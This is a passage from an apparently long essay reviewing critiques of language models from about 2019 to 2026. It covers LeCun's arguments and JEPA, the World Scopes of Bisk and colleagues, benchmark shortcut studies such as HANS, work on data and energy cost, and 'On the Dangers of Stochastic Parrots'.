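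These tests are good evidence that nobody should have used GPT-3 as a doctor in 2020, and OpenAI's guidelines already listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. The tests are much weaker evidence about what the model had learned, because Riera and colleagues published only one or two conversations for each job and didn't say how often GPT-3 succeeded. They also found that its answers depended heavily on the wording of the question and on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. At a high temperature, GPT-3 gave two opposite answers to the same input. The insurance failure is especially hard to interpret, because Brown and colleagues had found that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers without error. GPT-3 may have had trouble finding the charges in the table or understanding the question.

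Riera and colleagues concluded that several narrow models trained on labelled data still beat one ambitious general model, though they expected language models to improve quickly. Their conclusion favours supervised learning over the self-supervised learning that LeCun advocated, so it was an odd result for him to promote.

The post is best known for comparing attempts to build intelligent machines by making language models larger to attempts to reach the Moon by building airplanes that fly higher. "You might beat altitude records," LeCun wrote, but reaching the Moon requires a completely different approach. The comparison is compatible with every scaling law, since it grants that each new airplane flies higher than the last. But there is a known reason no airplane will reach the Moon, which is that wings need air. The Nabla tests showed that GPT-3 still performed poorly, but they did not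 identify anything that would stop a larger model from improving.

### Five levels of experience

*Experience Grounds Language*, which had appeared that April, offered one proposal for what was missing. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) start from a saying common in NLP courses, that you can't learn language from the radio. They thought their field was trying to do just that with the internet. The twelve authors included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun.

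They sorted language learners into five levels, called World Scopes, by what a learner has access to, and set an entry test for each of the top three. The last two columns of the table show where these tests place typical systems of 2020 and late 2026, though the 2026 placements are necessarily rough.

| Level | Entry test | 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Curated text | None | Grammar parsers trained on hand-annotated sentences | The same kind of parser |
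| 2. The internet | None | BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 | Models trained only on text |
| 3. Perception | The learner cannot succeed without sight, hearing or another sense | Systems that answer questions about photographs | Chatbots that accept images and sound |
| 4. Embodiment | Nobody can list all its possible actions and their consequences | A few robots that follow restricted commands | More capable robots, and perhaps agents that operate computers |
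| 5. Social interaction | Its goals require cooperation with a person | Early experiments with cooperative games | Chatbots trained on human ratings, but only in part |

Bisk and colleagues illustrate the first four levels by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner at the first level knows only that all three are objects a person can hold. At the second, a learner with internet data may also find that oranges and baseballs both roll. At the third, video shows how easily each one squashes, though a learner that has only watched baseball may misjudge how hard it can squeeze an orange. At the fourth, a learner that has handled all three knows that the orange and the baseball feel alike in the hand, while the orange and the banana both have peels and can be eaten.

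The fifth level concerns what words do to other people. Someone who sees "BULL" painted on a fence has to work out that a person put it there as a warning, and that the bull is on the other side. A toddler who calls someone lame learns what the word means partly from the reaction.

The problem with the orange example is that Bisk and colleagues explained the answer in text, which a language model can now read. People describe much of what they learn by handling things. The levels therefore limit what a model can learn from text only if some of what experience teaches cannot be put into words yet is needed to understand them. Bisk and colleagues say that much intuitive knowledge is "possibly incommunicable by language". Their argument depends on how much of this knowledge is incommunicable, which they did not try to measure.

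Bisk and colleagues did offer figures for another claim, that larger text models were bringing diminishing returns. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word, GPT-2 and two larger models all scored below 68 percent. GPT-3, with ten times as many parameters as the largest of these, still failed a quarter of the test. Bisk and colleagues wrote that "the slope of the increase is quickly decreasing", but their figures show the opposite. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to the largest model's 17 billion had added less than five points, and the next tenfold increase, to GPT-3, added eight. GPT-3 also scored 86 percent when its prompt included examples.

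Bisk and colleagues had a better reason to doubt scaling, based on how language models learn. Training a model to predict words gives rare events little weight, so common patterns may obscure them. They thought a neural network was unlikely ever to reliably infer that people, events and causes exist unless something pushed it toward that conclusion. Branwen had accepted that such things barely affect the average loss, but expected a large enough model to learn them anyway.

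Since 2020, developers have mostly tried to reach the higher levels by adding images, actions and human ratings to models that had already learned from text. Whether they have succeeded depends partly on how the levels are defined. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) argues that having a physical form is not enough for embodiment, because people experience everything through their bodies. By that standard, a language model that controls a robot arm is still some way from level 4. Bisk and colleagues also wanted a learner at level 5 to persist through time and have experiences of its own, and rating a model's individual answers gives it very little of either.

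Some researchers have changed fields to work on level 4. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel in his eighth year of studying language models that he was hitting a dead end.

### Compounding errors

LeCun later gave more technical reasons why language models would fall short. The most quoted one is about the length of their answers. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time. In the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

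P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate e is 1 percent per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about one time in 23,000. To have an even chance of getting 1,000 tokens right, the model would need an error rate below 0.07 percent per token. LeCun concluded that these models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

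The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error, whatever came before, which is often untrue of real text. Most tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain, and a writer makes real decisions at only a few points. If an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 20 such decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and the other tokens are always correct, the whole answer is correct 82 percent of the time.

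The formula also treats every error as final. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that a model computes each token from the text so far and carries no other memory from one token to the next. That text includes any earlier mistake, so the model has a chance to notice and correct it. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 10 percent chance of recovering at each token, it will be on track about 91 percent of the time, however long it writes.

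A rather extreme counterexample came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge admitted making it far longer than necessary, but the checker still had to accept all of it. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrectable error, the odds against a correct proof would have been about 36 million to one.

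In the *Dædalus* interview, LeCun distinguishes a pure language model, which writes its answer straight through, from systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second component to pick the best. He says the second kind "are no longer pure LLMs" (large language models), and points out that a computer can check proofs and programs. On this account, the checker was part of the redesign he had asked for, but the change was smaller than he had in mind because the central model still predicts tokens. He considers generating candidates and picking the best a very primitive form of search.

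In his 2024 slides, LeCun had also listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as calculators among the things language models were bad at. One reason he gave was that a model does a fixed amount of computation between input and output. The amount is fixed for each token, but a model that writes out its intermediate steps does more computation on a longer problem.

### What a four-year-old has seen

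LeCun's second argument compares the amount of data a language model and a young child receive. His slides describe a model trained on ten trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. LeCun estimates that the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry about ten bytes a second each. At that rate, a child receives as much data as the model in about 300 waking hours. By the age of four, after about 16,000 waking hours, the child has received 1.1 quadrillion bytes, more than 50 times the model's total.

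LeCun's figures suggest that children may learn to talk from so few words because they also learn from what they see. Nativists attribute this ability to innate structure instead.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Each moment of video looks much like the last, so most of the child's quadrillion bytes are repetition, while people condense what they know when they write it down. Marcus's example of blind children also makes the 50-fold difference seem less important, since they receive almost none of this visual data.

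In a 2022 essay, LeCun and the researcher Jake Browning made the same argument without numbers, saying that most human knowledge, and all animal knowledge, is not in words. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* reports their view that a system trained on language alone would always fall far short of people, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". LeCun also predicted that no text model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table.

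### Prediction without the details

LeCun's third argument is that although video is rich in information, training a model to predict the next frame, as GPT-2 predicts the next word, does not work. When BERT fills the gaps in "The ___ chases the ___ in the savanna", it can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, with high ones for "lion" and "cheetah". Nobody can list a probability for every possible picture, because even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10^3010 possible versions. Most of what changes from frame to frame is also unpredictable and unimportant, such as how each blade of grass moves while a ball rolls across a lawn.

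LeCun wants a machine to leave out such details before it predicts anything. He compares this to physics, where the gas laws relate pressure to temperature and ignore where each molecule is. His design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and it learns from pairs of observations:

1. One network, an encoder, turns what the machine has seen so far into a list of numbers, its representation.
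2. An encoder does the same for what happens next.
3. A third network, the predictor, estimates the second representation from the first. It may also take into account an action, and a variable that stands for whatever the past cannot reveal.
4. Training adjusts all the networks to bring the estimate closer to the second representation.

The encoders could produce the same numbers for every input, which would make prediction perfect but useless. One method that LeCun helped develop prevents this by requiring each number to vary across inputs and discouraging the numbers from duplicating each other.

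If the predictor also takes actions as input, it becomes a world model, which estimates the state of the world after a possible action. A machine could then plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal state. In LeCun's example, someone at New York University who wants to be in Paris must get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires getting down to the street. Each stage of the planning uses a more detailed model.

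Marcus had also called for a model of the world and for separate parts that engineers would design. LeCun's full proposal has modules for perception, memory, planning and scoring outcomes, so by 2022 their views were closer than they had seemed when the two argued over GPT-2. But LeCun still expected the world model to come from data and did not want rules or symbols in it. His view fits the weak scaling hypothesis well, since he expects a few more conceptual breakthroughs before machines match people.

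The case for JEPA is much stronger for video than for text. LeCun (2025) repeats in lecture slides that predicting raw data works only for text and other data made of separate symbols, and in *Dædalus* he says that in language, having to predict every detail is "not too much of a problem". His argument therefore explains why GPT-3's training method is hard to apply to video, but it gives no reason to expect a text model to fail at anything people do in text.

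### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun criticized language models for years while his employer, Facebook, kept building them. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, released a chatbot in 2022 that was sometimes offensive, and withdrew the demonstration of a scientific model called Galactica after three days, according to Fortune (2023). Its later Llama models were more successful. LeCun left in late 2025 after about twelve years as chief AI scientist. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a startup that has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

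His conclusion has not changed. PPC Land reports that at a seminar in September 2025 he again called autoregressive language models doomed. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS", according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He was still calling language models a dead end in July, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In September he argued against predicting pixels in a lecture at a computer vision conference, which Leiphone covers in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

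LeCun's criticisms of language models have shifted, though. In 2020 he said GPT-3 was poor at answering questions, and in 2024 he said language models were poor at reasoning and mathematics. At Brown he said they manipulate language well enough to fool people into thinking they are smart, but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He also warned that almost none of the then-popular AI agents could predict the results of their own actions, which might make them dangerous. In *Dædalus* he adds that developers must train a language model for every kind of situation it will meet, and that there will always be unusual questions they did not prepare it for. He also discusses a future in which AI systems are better than scientists at solving individual problems, while people still decide what to work on.

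LeCun's case is now strongest on the physical world, but his own alternative, JEPA, has yet to prove itself there. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 offered a mathematical proof in support of JEPA's training target but found that current models were still brittle. LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human intelligence.

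## NLP researchers on misleading benchmarks, data and cost

BERT had outscored people on a well-known reading test, so anyone who said it did not understand language had to explain its scores. Bender and Koller, Marcus, and LeCun mostly argued from what they thought such models lacked. Other NLP researchers examined how BERT got its answers and found that it often relied on shortcuts, which are superficial patterns in a dataset that let a model answer correctly without the skill the test was meant to measure. Some also objected to how much text, money and energy larger models used, an objection that would apply even if the models came to understand language.

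### An argument test that BERT passed without the arguments

One of the tests that BERT did surprisingly well on was about reasoning. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. One warrant makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes it support the opposite. For example:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
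- Reason: Nobody has to use Google.
- Warrant A: Other search engines don't send their users to Google.
- Warrant B: Every other search engine sends its users to Google.

The answer is A, because people have no real choice if every other search engine sends them to Google. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reports that a simple language model did no better than chance and concludes that looking at which words occur is not enough to solve the test.

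Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on the test's 1,210 training examples twenty times with different random starting values. The best run got 77 percent right, only three points below people with no training in the task. This made them suspicious because the task didn't supply the knowledge about search engines and monopolies that a person would use.

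In "Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that the word "not" hinted at the right answer. Each question asked which of two warrants, or assumptions, connected a reason to a claim. In 64 percent of the questions, "not" appeared in only one warrant, and choosing that warrant was right 61 percent of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", gave weaker clues. They then removed the claim and the reason from every question, which should have made the task impossible, but BERT's best run still got 71 percent right.

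Finally, Niven and Kao balanced the clues by adding a copy of each question with the claim reversed, such as "Google is a harmful monopoly", and the same reason and warrants. Warrant B is the right answer to the new question. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't pick the answer from the warrant's wording alone. BERT, still trained on the original questions, averaged 50 percent on the balanced test, and its best run got 53 percent. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

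The balanced test is strong evidence for this. The researchers also claimed that shortcuts explain the full 77 percent, which is harder to establish because they added up differences between the best runs. The averages don't add up the same way, since BERT averaged 66 percent when given only the warrants and 60 percent when also given the reason.

The word "not" also predicted answers barely better than chance on the final test set, so BERT must have combined many subtler clues. Niven and Kao took this as a sign that BERT was a very strong learner, though it had learned the wrong thing.

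The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* praised Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao for distrusting their own success instead of submitting another paper about a record score. Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test whose name alludes to the same horse. HANS tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, and it got 84 percent right on MNLI's own test. They suspected BERT had learned to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words.

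Here is one of their examples:

- First sentence: The doctor was paid by the actor.
- Second sentence: The doctor paid the actor.

Every word of the second sentence is in the first, so a system that uses the shortcut answers that the first implies the second. The correct answer is no, because the actor was the one who paid. If the second sentence were "The actor paid the doctor", the correct answer would be yes. The two versions contain the same words, so a system that only checks for overlap can't tell them apart.

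HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. A system might treat any unbroken run of words in a sentence as true, and so conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. Or it might treat any complete clause as true, and conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. The test has 10,000 questions for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer to half of them. Guessing would score 50 percent in every cell of this table.

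| Shortcut | BERT's accuracy when the shortcut works | BERT's accuracy when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | 95% | 16% |
| The words are an unbroken run | 99% | 4% |
| The words are a complete clause | 98% | 16% |

People recruited online got 76 percent right, and did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. Three linguists got 97 percent.

McCoy and colleagues traced the shortcut to the training data. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it, so it gives the right answer about 89 percent of the time when it applies. Together, though, these pairs make up less than one percent of MNLI. Unless they are much more common in MNLI's test set, the strict shortcut can explain only a small part of BERT's 84 percent accuracy. A looser tendency to predict entailment when many words match could explain more, but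 HANS doesn't measure that. HANS shows that BERT could get a high MNLI score without a basic skill, but not that most of its score came from shortcuts.

The researchers also added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT then got essentially everything on HANS right. They thought its earlier failures came largely from the original data, because other experiments had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI had not led it to use this knowledge.

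But when they left some kinds of sentence out of the added examples, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut, apparently giving every passive sentence the same answer. In one run they left out passive sentences where the answer was no, and BERT answered yes to all of them. In another they left out passives where the answer was yes, and it answered no to all of them. Another team's test of word overlap used comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On the cases where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

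### Robins that are not birds

Fine-tuning makes both of these results harder to interpret, because the labelled examples may have taught BERT the wrong thing. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, avoided this by testing BERT straight after pretraining. She took sentences from experiments on how people process language, removed the last word, and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to possible endings.

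BERT gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" as the ending of both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". It made the same mistake in every negative sentence of this kind, though it gave the true ending a higher probability in every affirmative one. The larger version of BERT did no better than the smaller one.

BERT did better on negative sentences that people might actually write. For "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", for example, a true ending is "easy" and a false one is "difficult". The larger BERT preferred the true ending in all the natural negative sentences, although there were only a few. Ettinger thought such statements were probably just more common in the training text. BERT also tended to rank contradictory words highly for the same sentence. "Difficult" and "easy" were both among its top five endings for both the positive and negative versions of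 the sentence about smokers.

A defender of BERT could reply that it was trained to predict text, not to produce true statements, and that people rarely write that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger largely agreed, and suggested that predictive models may not be equipped to learn what "not" means because the word often does little to narrow down what comes next. People's brains make a similar mistake at first. In a 1983 study, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word showed that people expected "bird" even after "is not a". Unlike BERT, people then notice that the sentence is false.

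### What a flaw in one model says about the next

These experiments tested BERT, and sometimes older and weaker systems, but people often cited them as evidence about language models in general. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objected to this. He thought researchers who were tired of hype had started to play down the field's successes, and that this had led to "many misleading or false claims" about the limits of the best systems. He worried that they would lose credibility when they warned about real harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants, and that people would be unprepared for much more powerful systems.

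A flaw in a benchmark and a flaw in a model are separate findings. The word "not" will give away answers in the argument test as long as anyone uses the original questions. But whether a new model relies on that clue depends on how it was built and trained, so researchers have to test the model for it.

Even the results from 2019 varied between models. On the HANS questions where the word-overlap shortcut fails, BERT got 16 percent right and three older systems got 1 or 2 percent. Ettinger also tested whether BERT could tell who did what to whom, for example that a waitress is more likely to have served a customer than the other way round. The smaller BERT preferred the right version in 75 percent of cases and the larger one in 86 percent. However, both versions failed every time on simple negative sentences like the one about robins. Nobody could have known from these numbers which failures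 would go away, and larger models later did better on several of these tests.

This reply does not fix the original benchmarks, though. If a test contains a shortcut, a larger model's high score is no better evidence of understanding than BERT's was. Stronger models can also find subtler shortcuts, so Niven and Kao thought controlling for them would matter more as models improved.

### As many words as a child hears

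Linzen (2020) argued in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that the usual ranking of models would be a poor guide even without shortcuts, because it ignored how much text each model had learned from. He compared several models with people.

| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| A person, before adulthood | Under 100 million |
| BERT (October 2018) | 3.3 billion |
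| XLNet (June 2019) | 13 billion |
| RoBERTa (July 2019) | 28 billion |
| T5 (October 2019) | 130 billion |

He estimated the figures for the last three models from the size of their datasets. The training text had grown about fortyfold in one year, and T5 was trained on at least 1,300 times as many words as a person hears growing up.

Many children hear far less than that limit. Recordings of an MIT professor's child from 9 to 24 months old captured about eight million words that the child heard or spoke. Children in poorer Western families hear about three million words a year. The Tsimane people of Bolivia talk to their children for about a fifteenth as much time per hour as highly educated American families do.

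Linzen wanted a second leaderboard for models that learn the way people do. All its models would train on the same text, and some rankings would allow fewer than 100 million words. Experts would write the test questions so that models couldn't rely on shortcuts, and nobody could fine-tune a model on examples from the test. He also wanted separate scores for several languages, with a model trained from scratch on each, because people can learn other languages without learning English first.

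Companies had plenty of English text to train on, and Linzen accepted that an engineer might just want the most accurate model available. But he cared about the older scientific goal of building a system that learns language as people do, and he feared that the large transformers at the top of the rankings might work well only with far more text than any person hears. The amount of text also matters to engineers working in other languages, most of which have far fewer than 130 billion words online.

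Another reply, which LeCun would also make, is that children learn from seeing and doing as well as from hearing. Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. He suggested testing this by training models on pictures and text together and measuring how much less text they needed.

GPT-3 appeared in the same month as his paper and complicated his case. He had asked for a leaderboard that favoured models able to learn a new task from a few examples, as people do. GPT-3 could do this much better than earlier models, but its developers had achieved it by training on even more text, further exceeding the amount of language children are exposed to.

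### Leaderboards and computing power

Anna Rogers, another NLP researcher, criticized rankings in a June 2019 blog post, *How the Transformers Broke NLP Leaderboards*. A leaderboard shows only a score, so a reader cannot tell whether a system won because of a better idea, more data or a bigger computer. She argued that beating a record with more data and computation is not in itself a research finding. Ranking by score also puts researchers with small budgets at a disadvantage, since a good new design tested on a small computer may rank below an old design tested on a huge one.

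T5 illustrates her concern. It scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, more than 20 points above BERT's score a few months earlier and just below the human score of 89.8. According to Linzen, the two models differed mainly in scale.

Supporters of scaling, however, considered this result an important finding. Two models with similar designs had got very different scores because one was larger and was trained on more text. Rogers could be right that leaderboards were a bad way to compare ideas, but in making that objection she assumed that more data and computation would raise the scores.

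Researchers can also compare ideas more fairly by training each design at several sizes and comparing the resulting curves. Hestness and colleagues had compared designs in much this way in 2017. A university group can measure the lower end of such a curve, but it has to hope that its design keeps its advantage at sizes it can't afford to train.

In *Mind your Language (Model)*, Luccioni and Rogers (2023) later criticized NLP researchers for constantly discussing large language models without a working definition of one, and for relying on assumptions about them that needed checking.

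### Energy and money

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated how much carbon dioxide was emitted in training NLP models. They measured the power computers drew during training and multiplied it by the training time each model's developers had reported. They then multiplied the result by 1.58 to account for cooling and other overheads, and by 0.954, the average pounds of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of American electricity.

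Training the smaller version of BERT took 79 hours on 64 graphics processors, which together with their computers drew about 12 kilowatts. The total, including overheads, was roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours.

| Work | Carbon dioxide (pounds) | Price of renting the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large 2017 transformer | 192 | $289 to $981 |
| Training the smaller BERT | 1,438 | $3,751 to $12,571 |
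| Training GPT-2 | No estimate | $12,902 to $43,008 |
| Searching automatically for a better transformer | 626,155 | $942,973 to $3,201,722 |

For comparison, they put the emissions of a return flight between New York and San Francisco at 1,984 pounds of carbon dioxide per passenger, and those of a car over its lifetime, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds. The search therefore seemed to have produced as much carbon dioxide as five cars, and this became the paper's most famous figure.

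Strubell and colleagues had better evidence about money, from the records of one of their own projects. Training the finished model once on rented computers would have cost at most $175. But they had trained 4,789 versions over six months, using 27 years of processor time, which would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000 to rent. They feared that researchers with good ideas but little money would have to work on something else, and proposed that governments pay for computers that academics could share.

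Roy Schwartz and colleagues made a similar case in *Green AI* (2019). They used "Red AI" for research that gets better results by using more computation. They accepted that it had produced valuable work but thought it had become too dominant. They wanted researchers to report what their models cost and to treat efficiency as a goal alongside accuracy. They hoped this would allow "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to write papers good enough for the top conferences.

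#### The correction

The estimate for the automatic search was far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, with help from the Google researchers who had run the search.

| Estimate | Carbon dioxide (metric tons) |
|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues | 284 |
| Corrected, in an average American data center | 15.2 |
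| Corrected, with the computers Google really used | 3.2 |

Google's researchers tested candidate designs on a smaller model, with an eighth as much text in each training step, and scaled up only the best ones. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that they tested every candidate at full size. Google's chips and data center were also more efficient than average. Journalists then misreported the search's emissions as those of training one model, though a search is usually done once and its result reused. When Google trained a single chatbot with the improved design, it avoided about 48 tons of emissions, fifteen times what the search had produced.

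The correction only slightly weakens the wider argument. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and released 552 tons, nearly twice the mistaken figure. That is about as much as a full passenger jet emits in three return flights between San Francisco and New York. They also agreed that researchers should report the energy they use, partly because the details needed for a correct estimate had been scattered through Google's original paper. Their figures leave out the manufacture of the computers, and most companies use more energy running their models than training them.

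Some of the same researchers later predicted that emissions from training would shrink. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) describes how better designs, chips and data centers could cut the emissions from one training task by a factor of 65. But *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that total impacts had kept growing despite such savings. Companies also replace their hardware often to save electricity, which moves some of the environmental damage to the factories and mines needed to make new hardware.

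None of this is evidence about what larger models can do, and anyone who thinks they can do a lot will find training them easier to justify. Emissions equal to three jet flights are small for a model that millions of people use, but large for a university department. For academics, though, who could afford to do research was probably a more pressing question than emissions. Google's free release of BERT helped, since anyone could fine-tune it cheaply, but it did not let academics study what happens when a model gets a hundred times larger.

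### On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) brought many of these objections together and asked whether language models could be too big. According to *Stochastic Parrots*, an article in *Science for the People*, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper. The paper is now best known for its title, which is about understanding, but most of it covers other topics.

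| Part of the paper | Subject | Does the objection depend on models not understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3 | Energy, emissions and money | No |
| Section 4 | Biased and undocumented training data | No |
| Section 5 | Research effort wasted on benchmarks | Mostly |
| Start of section 6 | Readers who see meaning in a model's text | Yes |
| Rest of section 6 | Harms from using the models | Partly |

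On carbon emissions, Bender and colleagues mostly repeated earlier work, including the 284-ton estimate, which Patterson and colleagues corrected the following month. They added that it was unfair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to suffer from climate change when nobody was building large models for their languages.

The section on data is more original. Bender and colleagues argued that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse. GPT-2's training text came from pages linked on Reddit, and in 2016 two thirds of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can reduce diversity further. One dataset's developers removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly related to sex, which would also have removed pages written by and for gay people. Another team had found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data.

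"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used the term "documentation debt" for what happens when a dataset becomes too large for anyone to document afterwards, so nobody can trace or fix its problems. It proposed collecting only as much text as a project could afford to document.

Following the rule strictly would probably have meant giving up models the size of GPT-3 and whatever they could do, because GPT-3 learned from hundreds of gigabytes of text, far more than any team could read. Bender and colleagues considered what people might lose, but their main example was speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf people. They argued that the largest models were too slow for live captions anyway and that researchers could look for other ways to improve the captions. They did not try to weigh the harms of larger models against their benefits in general.

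The claims about understanding are the weakest part of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The paper says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on benchmarks, and cites experiments that removed misleading clues from the tests. Such experiments can show that one model failed to understand one kind of question, but not that no language model understands anything.

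In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender, Gebru and their colleagues also drew on Bender and Koller's argument that text contains only form. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", with no communicative intent and no model of the world or of the reader's mind. They reasoned that this must be so because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a good reason to doubt that a language model has intentions, but it gives little reason to conclude that it has no model of the world, because much text describes the world.

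The harms they list do not all depend on this argument. Some occur because a system does not understand language. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". A system that understood him would not have made that mistake. Other harms could well get worse as models improve. Other researchers had found that larger models were more likely to reveal personal information from their training data, and that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, which extremists could use to fill their message boards. Someone who rejected Bender's argument about meaning would still have reason to worry about these problems.

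## Whether the documented failures disappeared as models grew

Marcus, Bender and Koller published the exact prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, so anyone with access to a newer model could retry them. People started doing this within weeks of GPT-3's release. Newer models got most of the old examples right, but it is less clear how much this proves or whether size was the reason.

### Old prompts on GPT-3

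In the summer of 2020 Branwen gave Marcus's GPT-2 examples to GPT-3, which generally handled them well. Another user got similar results by describing the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers correctly, then addressing the questions to him. Writing as Hawking, GPT-3 correctly answered that an anvil would crush a foot and that a bottle of hydrochloric acid would kill. But when the user asked how many cookies are on three plates with one cookie each, it answered eight. GPT-3 then wrote the user's next line as well, in which the user apologized for disagreeing and gave the answer as three.

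A text predictor isn't trained to make every character it writes answer correctly, so a wrong answer from one of them is weak evidence about what the model has learned. Branwen's rule was that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so a model that gives the right one in three tries out of ten has probably learned something.

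The rule works better for long answers than for short ones. Choosing the best of sixteen answers adds up to four bits of information. That is enough to pick one number out of sixteen, which is most of the information needed to answer a question about cookies, but it adds very little to a page of advice.

Branwen also tried Bender and Koller's prompts. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some rewording of the prompt, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael gave the advice little weight. The story was meant to illustrate how B would deal with a new situation and anticipate A's needs, and roughly recalling what the National Park Service recommends takes neither ability. The rewording also counts against GPT-3, since someone being chased by a bear cannot keep rephrasing the question.

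### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

Marcus soon wrote new examples with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. A colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran them because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3. Marcus and Davis described six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit is stained wears a bathing suit to court, and a bailiff politely escorts him in. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more".

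Marcus and Davis (2020) also published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless", with good reason. They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly. They kept no record of the dropped prompts.

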